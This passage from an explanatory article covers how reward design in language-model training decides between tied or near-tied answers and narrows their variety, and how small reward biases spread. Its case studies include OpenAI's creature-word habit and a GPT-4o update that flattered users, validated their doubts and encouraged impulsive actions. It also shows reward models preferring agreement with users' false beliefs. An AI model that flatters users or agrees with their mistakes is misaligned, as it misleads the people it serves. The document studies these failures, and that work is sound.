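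That extra weight is useful only if the rare successes are real. When a checker accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47, even if the checker accepted it by mistake. Dividing by the spread also provides no signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

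In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that ignoring real differences within those groups can lower accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a checker that treated all right answers as equal. As the model improved, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

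A second language model could still distinguish careful reasoning from careless, and it scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When these quality scores were the only reward, the answers grew longer and accuracy eventually crashed to 2.4%. Multiplying the quality score by the checker's verdict prevented the crash, but accuracy peaked at only 46.7%. Tan and colleagues got their best accuracy, 51.3%, by normalizing the quality scores among right answers only and adding the result to the usual advantage.

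They suggest that the multiplied reward left groups of all-correct answers with almost no advantage when the quality scores were similar. That can't be the reason, because dividing by the spread restores the advantages to full size unless the scores are identical. When every answer in a group is correct, both methods give the same advantages.

The methods differ when a group contains both right and wrong answers. For example, a group might have four wrong answers, three right answers with sound reasoning and one right answer whose reasoning scores 0.5. The multiplied reward gives that last answer an advantage of 0.13, so training mildly encourages it, whereas separate normalization gives it −0.56, so training discourages it. PAPO magnifies small differences on purpose, but only right answers can earn the extra credit.

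Separate normalization is not always safe. Wang tried a similar scheme in ALFWorld, capping how much the prediction bonus could contribute. The agent didn't collapse, but its success rate was 31%, well below the baseline of 49.5%. In Wang's setup, unlike in PAPO, the agent could earn the bonus while failing the task.

### Batch-wide scaling and win rates

Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of rewards across a whole batch of prompts, or replace each response's score with its win rate, the share of other responses in the group that it beats. The table shows how each choice affects the eighth response in the opening example.

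| Method | Advantage at a gap of 1 | Advantage at a gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Subtract the average only | 0.875 | 0.000875 |
| Divide by a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.00175 |
| Use win rates, then divide by the group's standard deviation | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Batch-wide scaling keeps a near-tie small relative to a clear difference on another prompt. The best comparison with group scaling comes from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that answer Reddit requests for film, book and music recommendations with a list of 20 titles. On average, 5.3 people had replied to each film request, mostly suggesting different films. The standard method rewards a list for matching the suggestions of one randomly chosen replier.

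The random draw accounted for 85% of the variance in advantages on the film data. In 55% of comparisons between eight lists, all eight got the same score, so the model learned nothing from them. Li and colleagues changed the scoring to give each list credit for any title that any replier had suggested, and sampled every request equally often. With a 2-billion-parameter model, recall (the share of the repliers' titles that appeared in the list) rose from 21.0% to 22.5%. Across all their models and datasets, the new method needed 25% to 53% as many training steps to reach the old one's final validation score.

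The choice of scale mattered less. In the 2-billion-parameter model, group scaling gave 0.5 to 0.7 points more recall than batch-wide scaling for each of three ways of computing the reward. In larger models, the choice made no clear difference for the pooled reward. Most of these rewards were 0 or 1, so small gaps between them were unlikely.

Averaging over repliers creates small gaps. If one list contains a title that one of 40 people suggested and the other seven lists contain none, the rewards are 1/40 and 0. Group scaling gives that title the same advantage as one that all 40 suggested, which magnifies the single vote fortyfold. In one run with Llama 3.2 3B, training on averaged rewards with group scaling broke down, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But when list length was controlled, averaging worked as well as pooling in the 2-billion-parameter model,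 so the fortyfold magnification is a worst case rather than the usual result.

Pref-GRPO trains on win rates. On the benchmark for following prompts, training on UnifiedReward's scores reached a reported 63.6, while training on win rates from a different model, which compares images in pairs, reached 69.5. When Wang and colleagues turned UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, the result was 64.3. Using win rates with the same reward model therefore accounted for only 0.7 of the 5.8-point gain, although it also made the drift towards dark images much weaker.

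Pref-GRPO attributes the improvement partly to win rates being more spread out than scores. But the method still divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the extra spread. If the judge ranks all eight images in a consistent order, the top one gets an advantage of 1.43 whether it is far better than the rest or barely distinguishable from them. Win rates do stop one unusually high score from dominating a group, which may be why the same reward model did less damage.

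Randomly reversing 10% of the pairwise results lowered the benchmark score only from 69.5 to 67.9. This is good evidence that the method tolerates random error, but not that it tolerates bias.

Win rates also don't show when the images in a group have become equally good. Each pair has one winner, so a group's average win rate is always one half, however good or bad the images are. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO still trains on such rewards, as a contest between the responses in a group, although no change in the model can raise the group's average. When the eight images are nearly identical, the judge must still pick a winner from every pair, and dividing by the spread gives the resulting order as much weight as a ranking of clearly different images.

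## What decides between options that the reward rates as equal?

When two responses earn exactly the same reward, which one the user gets may depend on a line of code, rounding error, the model's existing tendencies, luck during training or a slight bias in the labels. Rounding error and luck don't consistently lead to any particular kind of response, but existing tendencies and label biases can push many systems toward the same kind. Reward models rarely produce exact ties, but a checker that marks answers right or wrong produces them constantly, because every right answer gets a 1.

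### List order and rounding error

In best-of-n sampling, ties are usually decided by the maximum function in the code. Python's returns the first of several equal items. If the responses are in the order the model generated them, this is equivalent to choosing among the tied responses at random, because each is sampled independently and its position doesn't depend on its content. But if the list is sorted, the sort order decides ties. For example, software that compares equally rated hotels in alphabetical order will always recommend the Astoria over the Zenith.

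Ties also arise within a single response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding it always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions.

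*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used to run language models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, because 0.0043 is just over half a step and rounds up. Starting with 1 and adding the two small numbers separately gives 1, because each is less than half a step and is rounded away.

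*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software adds numbers in an order that depends on the shape of the calculation. That shape changes when the computer handles several requests together, so other people's requests can affect which of two closely scored words the model produces. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as a main reason most online models seem to answer the same prompt inconsistently.

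Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one example, "know" was more likely than "have" in one run, by 49.75% to 43.91%, and less likely by a hundredth of a percentage point in another. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before answering, so an early change of word can affect more of what follows. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 combinations, but didn't vary with 32-bit arithmetic.

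In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a model's top two logits. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and again in FP16, another 16-bit format. The outputs differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two logits in BF16 were exactly equal at the first token that differed. Where the outputs agreed, the typical gap was 5.9.

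Du and colleagues found that treating nearly equal logits as tied, and always taking the token that comes first in the model's vocabulary, had no effect. Changing the format typically shifted a logit by about 0.026, while the rule covered only gaps of around 0.001, so a tie in one format was often not a tie in the other. Recomputing the logits in 32 bits at the steps where they were closest, about 1% of the total, raised the share of identical outputs by up to 36 percentage points.

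Reward models that run in BF16 have the same problem. For scores between 1 and 2, the kettle gap of 0.02 is less than three BF16 steps. Between 4 and 8, it is smaller than one step, so the two scores could round to the same value. Rounding can also split a true tie, and a training method that divides by the spread of rewards would then give the resulting difference full weight. But these errors follow no obvious pattern that a model could learn, so they should mostly cancel over many prompts.

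### Equal rewards preserve old habits

Training with a KL penalty has its own tie-breaker. In the exponential odds formula, a reward gap of zero makes the factor exp(d/β) equal to 1 for every positive β, so

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

Suppose the reference policy recommends vinegar 30% of the time, citric acid 10% of the time, and otherwise gives a useless answer. If both good answers earn 1 and the useless one earns 0, ideal training with a very small β ends near 75% vinegar and 25% citric acid, which is still a ratio of three to one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that lowering β never helps a rare right answer catch up with a common one.

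At β = 0 the formula no longer applies, and all mixtures of right answers score equally, including a policy that gives the same right answer every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that even a very small penalty changes this. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and its right answers kept in their original proportions.

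This tie-breaker is fragile because a weak penalty protects variety only between equally accurate policies, and a real network can't reproduce the filtered model exactly. In an example of Dymetman's with three right answers and two wrong ones, one imperfect policy is right 93% of the time and stays close to the old proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second policy earns 0.05 more reward but has 0.78 nats more KL divergence, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

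### Luck during training

Models collapse more in experiments than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The formula could explain the runs that ended on 1 only if the untrained model hardly ever produced 2, and it can't explain the runs that ended on 2.

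Sampling probably accounts for the difference. Training uses a handful of sampled responses rather than the model's exact probabilities. Suppose vinegar and citric acid start out equally likely, and a group of eight happens to contain three vinegar answers, one citric acid answer and four useless ones. All four good answers get the same advantage, but three of them are vinegar, so vinegar's probability rises more and it tends to appear more often in the next group.

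In the earlier equation for training without a penalty, two answers with equal rewards have the same advantage, a, so the log-ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate a × (p_A − p_B). An exact tie would last forever, but any imbalance widens.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested this by using GRPO without a KL penalty to train a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started with equal probability, one came to dominate in each of five runs, the first output three times and the other two once each. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the output that started with the highest probability dominated in all five runs.

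An output that falls behind has little chance of recovering. If its probability is one in a thousand, it appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. The problem is slightly less severe in real training, because GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is right, so the drift slows as the model improves. The systematic part of the drift also depends on the update rule. Under the other idealization described earlier, in which each step multiplies the odds by exp(ηd), equal rewards leave the odds unchanged on average, and the only drift is random.

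A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards those of the reference policy. A smaller β doesn't change this target but weakens the pull, so chance can move the model further from it. This would reconcile the formula with the collapse in the 1-or-2 experiment, where β was between 0.001 and 0.1.

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn propose a way to keep a model close to its starting odds without a penalty. Their rule compares each reward with the reward predicted for that particular option, so an option stops gaining probability once the prediction is correct. In the simplest setting, equal rewards would then leave the starting odds unchanged. A small transformer trained this way on the prisoner's dilemma didn't settle on a single move, but its behaviour varied between runs and may have been drifting towards an even split.

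### Labels that favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who label preferences also break ties. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so labellers may favour typical wording even when it is no more useful. Zhang and colleagues use the reference policy's probability for a response as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

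r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term, ε, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) × log π_ref(y))

The last factor is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so the formula simplifies to

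π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful responses, the exponential factor is the same, so only π_ref(y)^γ separates them. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, γ is 3, and odds of 2 to 1 in the reference policy become 8 to 1. With β = 0.01, γ is 11 and the odds become about 2,000 to 1. Without the bias, they would stay at 2 to 1 for any β. A slight bias toward familiar text therefore turns small differences in probability under the reference policy into large ones, though two responses that start out equally likely remain so.

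To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Raters still tended to find the more typical response in a pair more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

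These values can't go straight into the formula because Zhang and colleagues measured log-likelihood per token, and the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. Using 0.57 with a β of 0.05 would give a γ of 12.4 and turn odds of 2 to 1 into more than 5,000 to 1. For two responses of 100 tokens each, 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 for the whole response, so γ is only 1.1. This still triples the odds between two responses whose log-likelihoods differ by 10 nats.

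Equally correct responses may also differ in usefulness. Typical wording may be clearer, in which case some of the measured α reflects a real advantage. But the direction of the effect is well supported, since two separate models gave similar estimates.

Bias in preference labels can't be the only cause of lost variety. Zhang and colleagues scored the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the loss came before any training on preference labels.

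### What models do when asked to choose at random

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 tasks in which no option was better than another, such as tossing a coin or picking one of several symbols. Half the tasks used text alone and half included an image. The instructions were to choose at random and to answer without reasoning first. Each model did every task 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

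The table shows how evenly the models spread their choices. A score of 1 means all options came up equally often, and 0 means the model always gave the same one. With four options and 50 tries, a model choosing uniformly at random would score about 0.98 on average.

| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Images, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
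| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the most extreme cases, a model gave one option 97% of the time when an even split would have been 25%. Kimi's scores show that the language of the instructions could matter a great deal. The experiment doesn't establish what broke the ties, because it didn't compare the models with their versions from before preference training.

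Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers often settle on the same answers. This suggests that chance in sampling isn't the main cause, since chance should lead each model to its own favourite. The researchers asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how similar the answers were using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

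Answers to the same request will naturally resemble each other, and Jiang and colleagues had no matched set of human answers to compare them with, so these numbers are hard to interpret on their own. The examples are more striking. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers, which fell into two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Two Qwen models gave the identical motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

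Similar training data, text written by other models and shared tastes among labellers could all make separate companies' models agree, whereas rounding error and sampling luck would not. Jiang and colleagues suggest similar training data and model-written text as possible explanations, but could not test them because the companies don't publish the details of their training.

### Getting the variety back

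Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. The most typical answer to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical answer to a request for five is a varied list. Software can then draw a joke from that list.

| Diversity score | One answer at a time | A plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
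|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Verbalized Sampling raised diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times, but asking for a list without probabilities achieved more than half of that gain, and nearly 90% of it for jokes. The probabilities made a larger difference when people rated how different two poems were. On a four-point scale, single answers averaged 1.90, lists 2.07 and Verbalized Sampling 2.39. In the Tulu experiment, the method kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. With smaller models, the added variety came with somewhat lower quality.

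Verbalized Sampling recovers the base model's tendencies rather than making the options equally likely. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name a US state, its answer was California 95% of the time. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text.

MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, does aim for equal probabilities, and it works during training. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference policy finds most likely. Every good answer y then gets the reward

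R(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The rarer an answer is under the reference policy, the larger its bonus. In the formula for the optimal policy, this bonus exactly cancels the answer's lower starting probability, so all good answers end up equally likely. Because MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold, it also removes the effect of typicality bias there.

In the 1-or-2 experiment, many MARA runs ended with a nearly even split. On creative requests, Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer with MARA and about 4.0 with GRPO, but most of these differences were within the margin of error. A second reward model, not used in training, scored MARA's answers higher. On each of two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% more high-scoring molecules, but the molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

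Equal probability is a stranger goal for written answers than for numbers, because an idea that can be worded a thousand ways would get a thousand times the probability of an idea that can be worded only one way. MARA also gives a bonus to any unusual answer that passes the threshold, including one that the reward model has overrated.

Lochab and colleagues take a related approach for right-or-wrong rewards, shifting some of the credit in each group of answers from common right answers to rare ones. In tests on three models, this raised the chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points on one competition. A general bonus for randomness improved the average by at most 0.2 points, since it encourages wrong answers as much as right ones.

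### Picking and choosing

Restoring variety is worthwhile only where its loss does some harm. A distinction from "Picking and Choosing" (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, helps to identify those cases. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent, like a shopper in front of a row of identical soup cans. Picking is common and sensible, since a shopper who insisted on a reason for taking one can over another could never decide.

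By this standard, an assistant that always recommends vinegar for cleaning a kettle does nothing wrong, since the user gets a clean kettle. A fixed answer may even be better than a varied one, because it is easier to check and two people who compare answers won't wonder which of them got bad advice.

Repetition matters more when the choice affects someone outside the conversation. Suppose a town has two equally good plumbers and a thousand residents ask an assistant for one. If each resident picked independently, both plumbers would get work. If the assistant always names the same plumber, the other gets none, although no customer is worse off. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. The difference matters to the plumbers because only the lottery guarantees each of them a known and equal chance.

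Some options are equal only on average. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases, in which there are reasons for each option but they don't settle which to choose. The brisk and warm replies to the panicking speaker may be such a case for one reader, while other readers have a clear favourite. If half of users want each kind, a model that always sends the warm reply disappoints half of them. A coin toss would disappoint just as many, so the assistant would need to ask users which they prefer or infer it from what they have said.

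Variety can also be the point of the request. If a hundred research groups ask for a hypothesis to test and all receive the same one, they gain little, however good it is. A name, plot or metaphor also loses value as more people use it.

Always giving the same answer also exposes every user to the same risk. Lochab and colleagues prove that spreading responses evenly over the right answers gives the best worst-case result when some of those answers stop working. If one of ten apparently equal answers turns out to be harmful, an assistant that spreads its answers evenly misleads a tenth of its users, while one that always gives the same answer misleads all of them or none. The expected number of misled users is the same if each answer is equally likely to be the harmful one. But with millions of users, an even spread makes it nearly certain that someone will encounter the harmful answer early,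 while most others are still getting good advice.

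## Have small reward biases visibly changed deployed models?

Reward biases have visibly changed models that millions of people use, and OpenAI has described two such cases in detail. Neither account gives the size of the bias, so neither proves that a small bias was enough to cause the change. In judging these cases and the related experiments, it helps to ask whether the bias was small, whether optimization caused the change, and whether the model could simply have been imitating its training data.

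### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and at first nobody was alarmed.

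The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. A second investigation led to the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The instructions explain part of that difference, but they stayed the same while mentions rose during training. To find out why mentions rose, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

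Neither that percentage, which counts datasets, nor the growth of the habit shows how large the gap in reward was. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, or about fortyfold. Under the exponential odds formula, a gap of 0.37 at a β of 0.1 would produce such a rise, and so would a gap of 0.037 at a β of 0.01. OpenAI has published neither the gap nor β, but it describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high", which doesn't suggest a near-tie.

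The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. Reused data probably spread the habit further. Developers often take responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

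OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI resorted to a written instruction for Codex, its coding agent. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant mentions.

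Optimization very likely started the habit, since the reward favoured creature words on the same tasks and mentions rose as training went on. Retraining a model without the Nerdy reward would have shown whether it did, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. Imitation probably explains much of the habit in GPT-5.5, although the text it imitated came from models that optimization had already changed. The case is good evidence that an unnoticed bias can alter a deployed model's style, but weak evidence about the effects of tiny reward gaps.

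### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

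Some of the account is plain fact. The new reward was part of the update, the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launch. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

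A made-up example shows how harmless changes could combine in this way. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.10 lower than a candid one on the primary reward and 0.15 higher on the thumbs reward, which has 10% of the total weight. The candid answer leads by 0.075 overall. If one change raises the thumbs reward's weight to 30%, that lead shrinks to 0.025. If a second change raises the weight to 50%, the agreeable answer leads by 0.025. For a model that initially gives each answer half the time, ideal training at a β of 0.01 would produce the candid answer 92% of the time after the first change and 8% of the time after both.

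Nobody outside the company knows whether the real rewards were so finely balanced. Going back to the earlier version restored more balanced answers, so something in the update was responsible, but it isn't clear which part. Each update also includes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, some written by existing models, so imitation might have contributed. If users did prefer the agreeable answers when they rated them, the thumbs reward measured its target accurately, and the mistake would be treating momentary approval as a measure of a good answer.

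### When does optimization increase agreement?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a bias in preference data makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. Each response either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

Under the exponential formula, ideal training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

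odds after training = odds before × M(agree) / M(correct)

M is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses of each kind, where r is the reward and β is the KL coefficient. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal of this coefficient.) Agreement becomes more common exactly when M(agree) is larger. If the reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, even a large multiplier may leave agreement rare.

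When optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so only the average rewards matter. Agreement then increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this condition back to the labels with a statistic B:

B = average of log[P(agreeing response preferred) / P(correcting response preferred)]

The average covers all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, weighted by how often the reference policy produces them. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between its two rewards. B is then the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones, and weak optimization increases agreement even if B is only slightly above zero.

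Real labellers don't follow the model exactly, and the guarantee for that case is much weaker. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees an increase in agreement only when B exceeds about 11 times the reward model's average error in predicting them. A uniform 51% preference for agreement gives a B of 0.04, so the average error would have to be below 0.4 percentage points. A slight bias may still increase agreement when the error is larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

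B can be negative even when labellers usually prefer agreement, as Shapira and colleagues prove with a counterexample like this one. Suppose all correcting responses score 0. Nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, which gives them a score of 0.41. The tenth wins only 1% of the time and scores −4.6. Labellers prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward for agreement is −0.09, so weak optimization reduces agreement.

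However, the counterexample holds only for very weak optimization. With these numbers, agreement falls only if β is above about 10. At a β of 0.1, agreement rises from 50% to 98%, because training has discarded the terrible responses and the ordinary agreeable ones score highest. The same reversal happens in every example built by the paper's method if β is small enough.

The opposite reversal can also happen. If every agreeing response scores 1, while 1% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0, agreement increases when β is 1 but nearly disappears when β is 0.1. Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring responses of each kind matter more than the average ones, so a small average bias in the labels doesn't reliably predict the final model's behavior.

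Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They used prompts from a set of factual questions with a user's mistaken guess or challenge added. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, while the correcting responses scored higher on the majority.

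They next ran best-of-n with a different model's responses. As n grew, agreement increased on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and decreased on the others. The result fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

These experiments don't measure any bias in human labels, so they don't test the first half of the theory. The gaps may also partly reflect style, because the instruction to support the user could have produced a warmer tone as well as agreement.

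The paper's proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β × log[M(agree) / M(correct)], or zero if this is negative

If training would otherwise have made agreement more common, the penalty keeps it exactly as common as in the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. If every agreeing response had an undeserved lead of 0.02, the penalty would be 0.02. The penalty would not reduce sycophancy already present in the reference policy, and it needs a detector that recognizes both false beliefs and subtle agreement. A strong optimizer might exploit that detector's mistakes too. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a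 similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

### Word choice: a small preference and a large change

Researchers outside the companies can measure the preference itself. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied words that readers associate with AI. They asked two versions of Llama 3.2 3B to continue about 9,850 medical abstracts from 2020. The Base version had no preference training, while the Instruct version had been through DPO and other stages. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the Base text to 125 in the Instruct text, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. The increase for "nuanced" is 8,342%, but the word appeared only about once in the whole Base text.

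Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. They used Llama Instruct to write many versions of 50 abstracts, and chose 30 pairs that were about equal in length but differed greatly in how many of the favoured words they contained. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that labels data for AI companies. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, in which people chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

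The 52.4% preference is small, equal to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.10, even though the pairs were selected to differ as much as possible. It may also be due to chance. The basic test finds a clear effect but treats all the ratings as independent. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split.

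The word "nuanced" is a further difficulty because it had the largest increase of any word, yet people chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when that version contained it. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off.

The cause of the change in vocabulary is also uncertain. Llama Instruct was trained to imitate example answers as well as to satisfy preferences, and the study can't separate the effects of the two stages. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the more likely cause, because no one has shown that imitation training makes models overuse words. But in the Tulu 3 experiment described earlier, imitation training reduced variety more than preference training did, so it could easily have changed the vocabulary too.

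### Lists and bold text: a planted bias

A controlled experiment on formatting gives much better evidence about the cause. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair with lists or bold text from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the answers were identical except that the preferred one contained a list. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that also differed only in the list.

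| Added list pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was at most about a hundred pairs, so the bias was rare in the data, but it wasn't slight, because every added label favoured the list. The percentages also measure only how often the list scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that always scored lists 0.02 higher in otherwise identical pairs would get 100%.

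The same caution applies to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The team found that in training data for widely used reward models, people chose the structured answer, such as one with a list, in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. On other pairs, which the team wrote to differ mainly in structure, the models scored the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time. This doesn't establish that the models amplified the preference, because a model that had learned the 65.5% preference perfectly could also score the structured answer higher that often. People who judged the new pairs also mostly preferred the structured answers.

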